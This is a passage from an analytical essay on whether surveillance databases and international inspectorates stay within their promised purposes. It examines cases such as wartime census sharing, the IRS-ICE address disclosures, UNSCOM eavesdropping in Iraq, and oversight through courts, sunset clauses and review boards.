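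In March 1942, less than four months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act. One section let the Secretary of Commerce give census information to any government department for use in the war, even if other laws prohibited it. This included information people had provided two years earlier under stricter rules.

The Census Bureau helped the Army remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. It supplied tables showing how many lived in each small area, sometimes down to the city block. The tables named nobody, so the old confidentiality rule would probably have allowed them too. Protecting individual answers does little for a group if the authorities can use the totals to find the neighbourhoods where its members live.

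For decades the US Census Bureau maintained that it had never handed over names. In 2007 the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer published documents showing that it had. In August 1943 it gave the Treasury Department, which was investigating a threat against the president, details of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. This was probably legal under a 1942 law in which Congress had publicly expanded access to census records, but historians established how officials had used that law only 64 years after the disclosure.

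The wartime power to share census answers lapsed in 1947, and the old confidentiality protection returned. A census officer who discloses someone's answers today faces up to five years in prison. In 1980 FBI agents came to a census office in Colorado with a warrant to search for evidence of staff fraud, but left without any confidential records. In 2010 the Justice Department told members of Congress that the Patriot Act did not override census confidentiality. The protection does not cover totals, however. In 2004 a privacy group revealed that the Census Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by city and postal code, compiled from published data.

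### Tax records and immigration enforcement

Until 1976 a president could open Americans' tax returns to other departments by executive order. President Nixon's aides had tried to use the tax authorities against people on his "enemies list", and Congress tightened the law in response, as a federal judge recalled in an opinion quoted by the campaign group Cause of Action. The rewritten section 6103 of the tax code makes returns confidential unless a listed exception applies. In a brief published by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2026), 115 members of Congress argue that the section was also meant to encourage people to pay, because they are more willing to tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about their income if it keeps the information confidential. For decades the IRS assured immigrants working without permission that it would keep their information confidential too.

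In 2025 the IRS agreed to share taxpayer information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people. The acting head of the IRS resigned over the deal, which relied on an exception in section 6103 of the tax code for criminal investigations outside tax law. The agency requesting the information must supply the taxpayer's name and address. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the information, and they may use it only for that case.

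ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people that summer, and the IRS sent 47,289. One ICE employee received all of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). Spending one hour on each of the 1.28 million cases would have taken that employee more than 600 years. The government replied that officials can meet the "personally and directly" test even if their investigation begins with a broad look at an agency's data. This resembles the argument that every American's phone records were "relevant" to terrorism, because both apply words written for individual suspects to a whole database.

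In February 2026 the IRS admitted that, for 42,695 of the addresses ICE supplied, it had matched names and taxpayer numbers but failed to check the address itself. Its software accepted any five or nine digits as a postal code, and some entries read "Unknown Address". Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026) reported a judge's conclusion that the IRS had broken the law approximately 42,695 times. The IRS estimated that under 5 per cent of all requests, or fewer than about 2,400 people, had incomplete or insufficient addresses. Its figure is lower because it includes only disclosures where a check would probably have found a fault, while the judge counted every disclosure made without the required check.

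The federal appeals court in Washington ruled differently on the agreement and on how the IRS carried it out. On 24 February 2026 it refused to block the agreement, holding that the law "straightforwardly" allows the IRS to disclose addresses in answer to a valid request (FedScoop, *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE*). On 8 September another panel of the same court upheld an order against the matching procedure, which it found to be a "dramatic change in agency policy" and probably illegal (FedScoop, *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*). The panel objected that the procedure did not require an address or limit disclosure to the officials working on each case. ICE can still make proper requests under the September ruling (MundoNow, *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE*, 2026).

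Since 5 February 2026, a separate order from a court in Massachusetts has barred ICE from viewing or using the addresses it already has. Thomson Reuters' *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing* reports that the government appealed, relying on the February ruling from Washington. At the 7 October hearing, judges on the appeal court in Boston repeatedly suggested that the government's reading could let it target nearly anyone's returns, according to Manganis (2026), in *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

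According to the rulings so far, the IRS broke the law by disclosing addresses in bulk, which allowed ICE to use them outside the tax system. But the statute contains an exception under which ICE could lawfully obtain many addresses in criminal immigration cases, if the right officials sent complete requests. The courts acted within months, much faster than they did on the NSA's phone records, partly because the agreement was public. ICE had still held the addresses for about six months before a judge told it to stop using them. In the September ruling, the court recognised that unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy".

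### Powers already on the books

The promises lasted very different lengths of time. The table shows how long each lasted, from the law or policy that set the limit to the departure described above.

| Case | Limit set | Departure | Time between | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | 2020 | 2020 | Months | Outside use under an existing police power |
| Eurodac | 2000 | 2013 | 13 years | Authorised expansion |
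| Council surveillance in Poole | 2000 | 2008 | 8 years | Breach |
| US census | 1929 | 1942 | 13 years | Authorised expansion, then outside use |
| US tax records | 1976 | 2025 | 49 years | Breach and outside use |

The tax rule lasted through every presidency from Jimmy Carter's to Joe Biden's, including Donald Trump's first term, before the agreement with ICE. Those decades of good conduct were some evidence of restraint, but they did not guarantee that the next administration would read the exceptions the same way.

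In Singapore, Britain and the tax case, officials relied on laws that were already in force. Singapore's police had the Criminal Procedure Code, British councils could investigate any crime, and ICE had an exception written into tax law in 1976. Someone who read only the public promises would not have known about these powers. The charter of a global DNA register might likewise allow searches only for pathogens, but police in a member state could use an ordinary court order to demand the records from any of the register's offices in their territory.

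Founders could close that gap with a clause like the one in Australia's federal law for COVIDSafe, which states that the limit prevails over every other power to obtain the data. The Justice Department's reading of the census law had the same effect. Such a clause protects the data from general powers that lawmakers have forgotten, but lawmakers can still override it, as happened with the census in 1942.

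### How often does this happen?

These cases drew attention because someone broke a promise. Journalists report it when the police access a health database, but not when they leave one alone. Such cases can therefore show that mission creep happens and how, but not how common it is.

The number of scandals reveals little about how many databases are used beyond their promised purpose, because the public may hear about most cases or only a few. Suppose governments run 1,000 databases, each with a promised purpose. If 50 are used for something else and the public hears about 90 per cent of those, there will be 45 scandals. There will also be 45 if 500 are used for something else and the public hears about only 9 per cent.

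The bias runs in both directions. Restraint rarely makes the news, which makes mission creep look more common than it is. But secret breaches go uncounted, as the census list did until 2007. A database that closes after three years, as TraceTogether did, also has less time to be put to new uses than one that runs for fifty.

There appears to be no systematic count of how many databases and emergency tools stay within their first purpose. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops reports that hundreds of publications a year use the term, but that nobody before him had analysed the concept itself. Without an agreed definition, researchers could hardly count cases consistently. *Creep and normalisation* (2014) called criminologists' study of how extraordinary powers spread into unintended areas "underdeveloped". Later researchers have mostly examined particular systems. In *Technology driven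 crimmigration?*, for example, Dekkers studies function creep in Dutch migration control, where officials regularly introduce new technologies and connect existing ones. Such studies can explain why a system changed, but if researchers chose the system because it changed, they cannot use it to estimate how many others stayed the same.

Yearly counts like those of the British surveillance commissioners are useful because they include operations that nobody complained about. But they show only how often officials used a power. Inspectors would have to examine a random sample of the files to estimate how often officials used it for the wrong purpose.

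In a better study, researchers would choose the cases before anyone knew how they turned out. Contact-tracing apps would be good candidates, because dozens of governments launched one within about a year and most made similar promises. Researchers could list every app, note what its privacy policy and the law allowed at the start, and check what the police, the courts and other agencies had done with the data by the time the app closed. The results would apply mainly to short-lived tools that held little data of interest to detectives. For permanent systems, researchers could take every database that a country's parliament created in, say, 1990, and follow the changes in its governing law. This method would find the authorised expansions, which all leave a public record, but would miss most of the breaches.

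## Have international inspectorates kept to their mandates?

Most international inspectorates since 1945 have stayed fairly close to their mandates. The worst known failure came in Iraq in the 1990s, when US intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections to spy on the Iraqi government and army. Inspectorates are the closest existing thing to the monitoring arm of a preventive world government, but they have less freedom than the governments in the previous cases. Those governments wrote the rules for their own databases and could rewrite them, whereas an inspectorate works under a treaty or a UN Security Council resolution and answers to many governments that distrust one another.

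### Owning the dangerous activity

In early 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, asked a small board of advisers how the world might control them. David Lilienthal, a public administrator, led the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. The board reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, so its plan became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

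The board doubted that inspection alone could work. If a treaty let each country run reactors but forbade it to use the plutonium in bombs, inspectors would have to track the plutonium and guess what each government intended. Rival governments would also be tempted to cheat.

The board therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left safer work, including most research, to individual countries "under license and a minimum of inspection". Because only the authority could legally open a uranium mine, a mine run by anyone else would be a "red light" in itself, and inspectors would no longer need to ask why a country had opened it.

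Running the plants would also keep the authority's staff at the forefront of the science. The board thought that a body with only police duties would soon fail to recognise new dangers, and that good scientists would not want to work for it. Acheson's committee agreed. In its letter introducing the plan, formally titled the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), it also praised the board for giving the authority only the activities that threatened international security.

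A preventive world government could own a few dangerous facilities instead of watching a great many people. Bostrom prefers a few closely monitored DNA suppliers for similar reasons. But this approach works only when the danger depends on something scarce, such as rich uranium deposits, so it would fail against "easy nukes".

The plan also made it possible for the authority to expand its own mandate. The authority would keep reviewing the line between dangerous and safe work, which the board expected to shift in either direction, and so would help decide how far its own powers reached. It would also hold the material for bombs. The board wanted to place plants and stockpiles to keep a strategic balance among nations, but this protected countries from one another more than from the authority.

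Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first. Soviet diplomats objected that inspectors with unlimited access would interfere in countries' internal affairs, and they expected the United States and its friends to outvote them in any international authority. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

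Stalin had another reason to keep inspectors out, since his scientists were secretly building a bomb, which they tested in 1949. Soviet leaders had also long regarded foreign inspection as a cover for spying. That suspicion was convenient for them, but later events in Iraq showed that it was plausible.

### What nuclear inspectors may see

The IAEA, which began work in 1957, checks countries' mines and reactors but owns none itself, an arrangement Lilienthal's board thought hopeless. Governments gave it narrow powers to make its inspections acceptable.

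The International Atomic Energy Agency's model agreement for members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, dates from the early 1970s. It limits safeguards to "the exclusive purpose of verifying" that a country does not divert nuclear material to weapons. *International Safeguards*, a set of lecture notes, explains that inspectors mostly follow the material at agreed "strategic points" in places the country has declared. They should ask for no more information than they need, and a government can reject an individual inspector.

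The agreements also limit how the agency handles the information. Iran's, for example, requires the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not share what it learns with other states, except for specific information that its board of governors needs to do its job.

Inspectors in Iraq kept to their narrow mandate of checking declared nuclear material, and so missed a secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. They regularly checked declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear site, while Iraqi scientists worked on the programme in other buildings there and elsewhere.

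Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text the agency's board approved in 1997. A country that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear work, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places with no declared nuclear material, often at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to look for traces of enrichment.

The inspectors' powers grew while their purpose stayed the same, but the governments under inspection could refuse the expansion, unlike the asylum seekers in the Eurodac database. At the end of 2024, 137 states had both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, while 47 had only the agreement, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Iran applied the protocol for two periods without ratifying it, and stopped in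 February 2021.

### Iran's accusations

Iran says the International Atomic Energy Agency has broken its promise of confidentiality. In June 2025, shortly before Israel attacked Iran, Iranian news outlets published what they described as captured Israeli documents. They claimed these showed the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, coordinating with Israel, and that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, Iranian officials repeated the accusation. They also blamed Grossi for a critical report that they said had helped lead to war.

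Grossi dismissed the idea that his report had caused the war and said little in it was new. In May 2025, the agency had made its own complaint, reporting that Iran had obtained and studied confidential agency documents.

Nobody outside Iran appears to have authenticated the documents that Iranian outlets published. Israel also had other ways to learn the scientists' names. In 2018, for example, its agents stole much of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse. The public evidence is too weak to show that the agency leaked, though it could hardly rule out a leak by one employee.

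The accusation still affected the inspections. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September he and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran declared that deal over on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

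By June 2026, after a second round of US and Israeli attacks, the Bushehr power station was the only declared facility that inspectors had been able to visit during the agency's latest reporting period. The agency did not know the precise location of a new enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, and could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was. Its last estimate of the stockpile, for 13 June 2025, included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure if enriched further.

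Little had changed by the autumn. In a confidential report of 13 November, the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, which it had still not inspected (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran cited its security and a US offer of a reward for nuclear information (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026). Such a reward could tempt an inspector as well as an Iranian engineer, so Iran has some reason for caution even if its earlier accusations are false.

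### Eavesdropping through UNSCOM

After the Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find them and oversee their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The inspectors had the right to go anywhere at any time. They supervised or confirmed the destruction of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, but Iraq repeatedly obstructed them and concealed the full extent of its biological programme until 1995.

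UNSCOM had no intelligence service and relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments. It increasingly needed those governments' help to find what Iraq was hiding. Two eavesdropping operations followed. UNSCOM's leaders approved one and apparently did not know about the other.

The approved operation began in 1995, when Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine officer, asked Israeli intelligence for radio scanners that inspectors could carry around Iraq. UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, approved the missions in 1996. Inspectors recorded the coded radio messages of Iraq's security forces and gave the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. This account comes from a *Washington Post* article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*

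The forces that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone listening for orders to move a missile would therefore also learn about Saddam's protection, which interested the US government because it wanted him out of power. Even an honest rule limiting the recordings to weapons work could not have stopped the listeners from hearing about his security.

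UNSCOM soon lost control of what it had collected. In September 1996 Ekeus complained in a memo to the director of the CIA that the commission had run three of these missions and received none of the data. Gellman (1999) quoted the memo in an article of 6 January 1999, and also reported that advisers to Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, believed UNSCOM had helped the United States to undermine the Iraqi regime.

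In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and replaced the scanners with automatic monitors that sent intercepts by satellite to the NSA. American officials said the change protected inspectors from being caught with the equipment, while Ritter accused them of pushing Britain and Israel out to gain full control. The NSA returned partial transcripts, and only UNSCOM's new chairman, the Australian Richard Butler, and his American deputy could see the intercepted material. Officials insisted that they passed on everything relevant to weapons, but UNSCOM could not check this. When its staff grew suspicious, the Americans invited them to the NSA to inspect the raw material.

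The other operation used UNSCOM's cameras. From 1993 the commission built a remote monitoring system that came to cover more than 300 sites. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996 they began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. On 2 March 1999 Gellman reported that the American technicians who installed the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas in the stations to pick up the Iraqi army's microwave traffic. Most of that traffic had nothing to do with banned weapons, so intercepting it would be a clear case of outside use.

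The story about the hidden antennas is probably true, but nobody has proved it publicly, and the evidence is weaker than for the scanners. US officials confirmed the scanner operation in January 1999, a day after denying a joint effort to penetrate Saddam's security units, while the antenna story relied on anonymous officials and classified documents. Ekeus did not believe it, because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. But spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House declined to repeat their earlier categorical denials. Some UNSCOM technicians had also noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals that coincided with flights by American U-2 spy planes.

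The officials behind the operation told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control. They went ahead because they thought the stakes were high and discovery was unlikely. In the earlier model, a low chance of discovery makes the expected loss small, and the United States' share was smaller still because most of the loss would fall on UNSCOM. An outside user can therefore have even less reason for restraint than the authority whose access it uses.

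UNSCOM's staff left Iraq in December 1998, just before US and British air strikes. The reports of spying came later and made it much harder for the staff to return. The Arms Control Association wrote that the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. Butler told associates that if the story of the antennas was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

### How UNMOVIC tried to prevent a repeat

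In March 1999 a UN panel chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended resuming the inspections in Iraq with changes. According to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the panel wanted monitoring to be "if anything, more intrusive" than before. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, also wrote that nobody should use the monitoring for any purpose outside the Security Council's resolutions.

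That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, led it. His plan for the new body, published by the United Nations (2000), changed how it would hire staff and handle information:

- Most staff would work for the UN, which would pay them. They could not take instructions from any government, and experts whom governments lent without charge could join only in special circumstances with the chairman's approval.
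- Apart from the chairman, only one office would accept intelligence from governments. Its head would judge whether the information was useful for finding weapons and would share sensitive material only with people the chairman named.
- Intelligence would flow one way, from governments to UNMOVIC. Its staff could ask a government to clarify a tip but could not send back what they had found.
- A technical division would obtain, install and maintain the monitoring equipment.

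The one-way rule would have banned Ritter's missions, whose recordings went to three governments. The technical division would have made hidden antennas harder to install, because its own staff would have been responsible for the relays. But the UN could still have hired a spy, and someone willing to bug a camera relay would also be willing to break a staff rule.

No comparable scandal has emerged from UNMOVIC's work in Iraq, but that work lasted less than four months, from November 2002 until the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Blix later said he suspected that the United States had bugged his office and home in New York, though he had no proof. He also suspected that pictures an American official had shown him came from inside UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC's rules on handling information applied to its own staff and could not constrain member states' intelligence agencies.

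### Chemical inspections and managed access

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its 193 member states do not make or keep chemical weapons. Its inspectors enter commercial plants, where an honest company may have valuable secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore allows managed access, which lets the host shield unrelated secrets while proving that it complies.

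During the most intrusive inspections, staff at a plant may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can ask the inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of searching every one, or to test samples only for listed chemicals. If the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. Designers of inspections for nuclear warheads and AI data centres also have to protect sensitive information while satisfying inspectors.

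Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state, which has no right to refuse it. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments may fear retaliation, or embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and many prefer to raise suspicions privately. There is therefore little evidence about whether the protections against abuse would hold. The lack of requests is also limited reassurance, because a future government could start using the power without changing the treaty.

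The OPCW's member states voted for the most disputed expansion of its powers. Its inspectors in Syria could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not name who had used them. A separate body, which the OPCW ran with the UN, had named culprits until late 2017, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate in the Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. In April 2020 its new team for identifying them blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017.

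Russia, Syria and other opponents said the decision to let the OPCW assign blame for chemical attacks unlawfully extended its mandate. They argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the OPCW would need a formal amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention. A single vote against such an amendment would have defeated it. Supporters replied that the convention already lets its members act to ensure compliance, and that naming attackers helps uphold the ban on chemical attacks.

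Supporters had the stronger argument about the purpose of the ban, since a ban on chemical weapons means little if nobody may say who used them. But opponents were right that the new power went beyond what inspectors had done before. The expansion was authorised, and the governments that voted against it could not block it. Even with the new power, the organisation could not force its way into Syria, whose government refused to work with the new team.

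### A harmless new use for test-ban data

An inspectorate can expand its work without creating a danger. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its preparatory organisation already runs a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories. The network checks for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and tests the air for radioactive particles.

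The same instruments detect earthquakes. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people, member states agreed to test the use of the network's data in tsunami warnings, and later approved formal agreements with warning centres. The data now reaches these centres within minutes, which gives them more time to alert people on the coast.

Giving earthquake data to warning centres was a new purpose, which a strict purpose limitation would have forbidden. It caused little concern because the governments involved openly discussed and agreed to it, and sharing the data harmed nobody. In November 2017 two of the network's underwater stations helped the search for the *San Juan*, a missing Argentine submarine, by picking up a sound near its last known position. Argentina welcomed the help, but a navy trying to hide a submarine might not welcome the same ability. A charter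 could allow such uses case by case, with the agreement of anyone the data might harm.

### Would restraint survive without consent?

International inspectorates mostly kept to narrow mandates while they depended on governments for money, staff, access and enforcement. The IAEA cannot punish anyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency can report a violation to the Security Council, which may then impose sanctions or authorise force. Blix made a similar point about access in February 2000, saying that inspectors "cannot shoot their way to any sites", according to the Acronym Institute.

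A government that thinks inspectors have overreached can shut them out or leave the treaty. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. Governments can also refuse to create an inspectorate. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, partly because the United States rejected a proposed verification system over concerns about proprietary information.

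A preventive world government would exist to overcome refusals like these. The inspectorates earned their good record while governments could expel them, so it is weak evidence of how an authority that can't be expelled would behave.

UNSCOM came closest to such an authority, because the Security Council imposed it on a defeated Iraq and gave it unrestricted access. In 1999 James Rubin, a State Department spokesman, said Iraq was a different case because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. He was trying to reassure governments that had accepted inspections elsewhere, but a preventive world government's inspections would be more like those in Iraq than the voluntary ones.

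The UNSCOM case alone is not enough to show that the lack of consent caused the spying. The United States was both Iraq's enemy and UNSCOM's most important helper, so American agencies had an unusual motive and opportunity to spy. UNSCOM's leaders were deceived more often than they were dishonest. A world authority with its own engineers and analysts would not need to borrow them from a member state, which would remove one route for spies. But its own staff could misuse the system without outside help.

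The inspectorates may also have shown restraint for reasons other than their dependence on governments. Their boards include rivals, such as the United States and Russia, that watch for favouritism. Their inspectors are trained in specialised tasks such as weighing uranium or sampling chemicals, and their instruments reveal little about anyone's politics. A federal world government could keep rival regions on the board of its monitoring authority and create a separate inspectorate for each danger. This would preserve some of the restraint, as long as the dangers could be found in particular materials and facilities. Rivalry between the regions would be a weaker check if the authority controlled their police and money.

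Consent has also protected governments rather than individuals. The IAEA counts a country's uranium, and the country's ambassador can complain if inspectors ask for too much. Universal monitoring would cover individuals, who have no ambassador to complain for them. If the authority were recording a biologist's DNA orders, she could not reject its inspectors, cut its budget or withdraw from the treaty, even if her government still could.

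## Can institutions hold the watcher to its purpose?

If a biologist cannot turn away the inspectors who read her DNA orders, someone else must be able to refuse on her behalf. Governments have given this job to judges who approve searches, constitutional courts, legislatures that must renew surveillance powers, and overseers who watch an agency at work. Bostrom suggests panels of ordinary citizens. The protection any of these bodies gives depends largely on whether it can stop a search or only comment on it, and on who can dismiss its members.

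### Separating collection, approval and use

An agency that gathers data, decides who may search it and does the searching can misuse it without outside help. If different bodies do these jobs, misuse requires either several accomplices or a successful lie. Suppose a register of DNA orders has a keeper, an approving judge and an analyst, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to help hunt an exiled scientist. The chance of misuse is 5 per cent if the analyst controls everything, but 1 in 8,000 if all three must knowingly agree and their choices are independent.

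But a dishonest analyst may be able to get a warrant by misleading an honest judge. In Britain, a minister and a judicial commissioner must both approve the most intrusive warrants. In 2019 the chief commissioner, Adrian Fulford, found that the way MI5, the domestic security service, had been handling intercepted material was "undoubtedly unlawful". The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in 2023 that the failings went back to late 2014 and that MI5 had not properly disclosed them to the people approving its warrants. The approvers had relied on MI5's own assurances about how it stored and deleted the data.

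The body that approves surveillance requests may also want the results. Soon after the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over records for its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. Since August 2010, an agreement between the EU and the United States has covered the data stored in Europe. Under it, the Treasury requests batches of messages by type and region, and Europol checks that each request is as narrow as possible before SWIFT may send anything.

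According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report* (2022), Europol received 33 requests in the three years to November 2021, took two days on average to check each one, and never had to ask for more information. The Commission credits this to better paperwork from the Treasury. But Europol also received almost half of the leads the searches produced, so it had a reason to keep the data coming. In 2011, Europol's own data protection inspectors had found that it approved early requests too vague to check, relying partly on spoken briefings. A world authority's approving body would be more independent if it received none of the intelligence.

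### Courts that can strike down a power

Constitutional courts can go further than refusing one warrant and strike down the law behind it. In April 2014, the EU's Court of Justice invalidated a 2006 EU directive in a case brought by the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland. The directive had required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The court ruled against it partly because it covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to serious crime.

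Governments still wanted the records, and in July 2014 the British Parliament passed a replacement law in four days. In December 2016 the court ruled that national laws could not require companies to keep everyone's records to fight crime either, but several governments kept such laws and continued to argue their case.

In October 2020 the court partly relaxed its position. It allowed a government to order general retention for a limited time if the country faced a genuine and serious threat to national security, either present or foreseeable, and a court or an independent body could review the order. France's highest administrative court found in April 2021 that France faced such a threat. The government issued a one-year order that October and renewed it in later years. In 2024 the EU court also let a French agency match internet addresses to the names of people suspected of illegal downloading,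 generally without a judge's approval, if companies stored the data in a way that kept it from revealing much about people's lives.

Within ten years, the court went from rejecting mass data retention as a means of fighting terrorism and serious crime to accepting a limited form of it to fight film piracy. This was not a complete reversal, since an internet address reveals less than a full log of someone's calls and movements. But the judges authorised an expansion of retention by interpreting the law, without a vote by lawmakers.

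The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch v UK* (2021), a case about interception that Snowden had exposed, that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must approve the operation at the start, the agency must assess at each stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate, and independent overseers must supervise the operation and review it afterwards.

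Britain's system failed this test in three ways. A minister approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts did not need prior internal approval to use terms tied to a particular person. The ruling came eight years after Snowden's disclosures, and Britain had already replaced the system by then. One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, warned that his colleagues had opened the gates to an electronic Big Brother in Europe.

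Founders who accept Bostrom's argument could not adopt the 2014 rule, because his Panopticon records people with no link to any crime. They would have to rely on something like the Strasbourg safeguards, which regulate mass monitoring without limiting how many people it covers.

Institutional safeguards would also work only if the world government obeyed its judges. In December 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia's system for intercepting phone calls violated the right to privacy. Later that month Russia adopted a law that let its own constitutional court declare the European court's rulings unenforceable. In 2022 the Council of Europe, the European court's parent organisation, expelled Russia. Expulsion is the Council's most severe sanction, and no outside body could impose it on a world government.

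### Powers that expire

Under a sunset clause, surveillance powers expire unless lawmakers renew them, so inaction favours privacy. In several well-known cases, however, lawmakers kept most of the powers they had promised would be temporary.

| Power | Adopted | First expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| British anti-terrorism powers | 1974 | 1975 | Parliament repeatedly renewed or re-enacted them, then passed a permanent law in 2000 |
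| 16 provisions of the US Patriot Act | 2001 | 2005 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006; the other two lapsed in 2020 |
| German counterterrorism powers | 2002 | 2007 | Parliament extended them three times and made them permanent in 2020 |
| US Section 702 | 2008 | 2012 | Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024; it lapsed in 2026 |
| British data retention law | 2014 | 2016 | It expired on time, and a permanent law replaced it |

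These prominent laws are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often lawmakers renew surveillance powers in general. But legislators have an incentive to renew them, because they may take the blame for the next attack if they let a power lapse and seldom take the blame for a stranger's loss of privacy if they extend it. They can also postpone the choice. In April 2026, hours before Section 702 would have ended, the House passed its second short extension of the month by 261 votes to 111, according to Michigan Public (2026).

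Deadlines have still forced governments to bargain. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it also tightened the rules on searches, a change it might never have debated without an expiry date. Sunset clauses are therefore more likely to get a power amended than ended.

When Section 702 lapsed, the surveillance continued under the secret court's existing approval. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), the lapse covered Section 702 and the powers to target Americans abroad, but not the older powers to wiretap and search with individual court orders. The government mainly worried that companies would stop cooperating. According to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026), Goitein expected any such resistance to be brief, because the secret court has 30 days to settle a challenge.

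Founders could write a stricter clause that ended collection on the expiry date unless a large majority renewed it. Judging whether the danger had passed would be harder, because the authority would supply most of the evidence. Legislators deciding whether to renew a search for engineered pathogens would have to ask the searchers whether it was still needed, and the searchers would lose their jobs if they said no.

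### Overseers whom a president can dismiss

In 2014, the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board criticised the bulk collection of phone records. The president appoints its five members, with the Senate's consent, to six-year terms. The board can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot block a search or close a programme.

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, a White House official asked the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign within two days. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, and the administration dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The Democratic chair also departed, leaving one Republican member, too few for a quorum. The Record reported that staff could continue approved projects, but that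 the board could not open new ones or close old ones.

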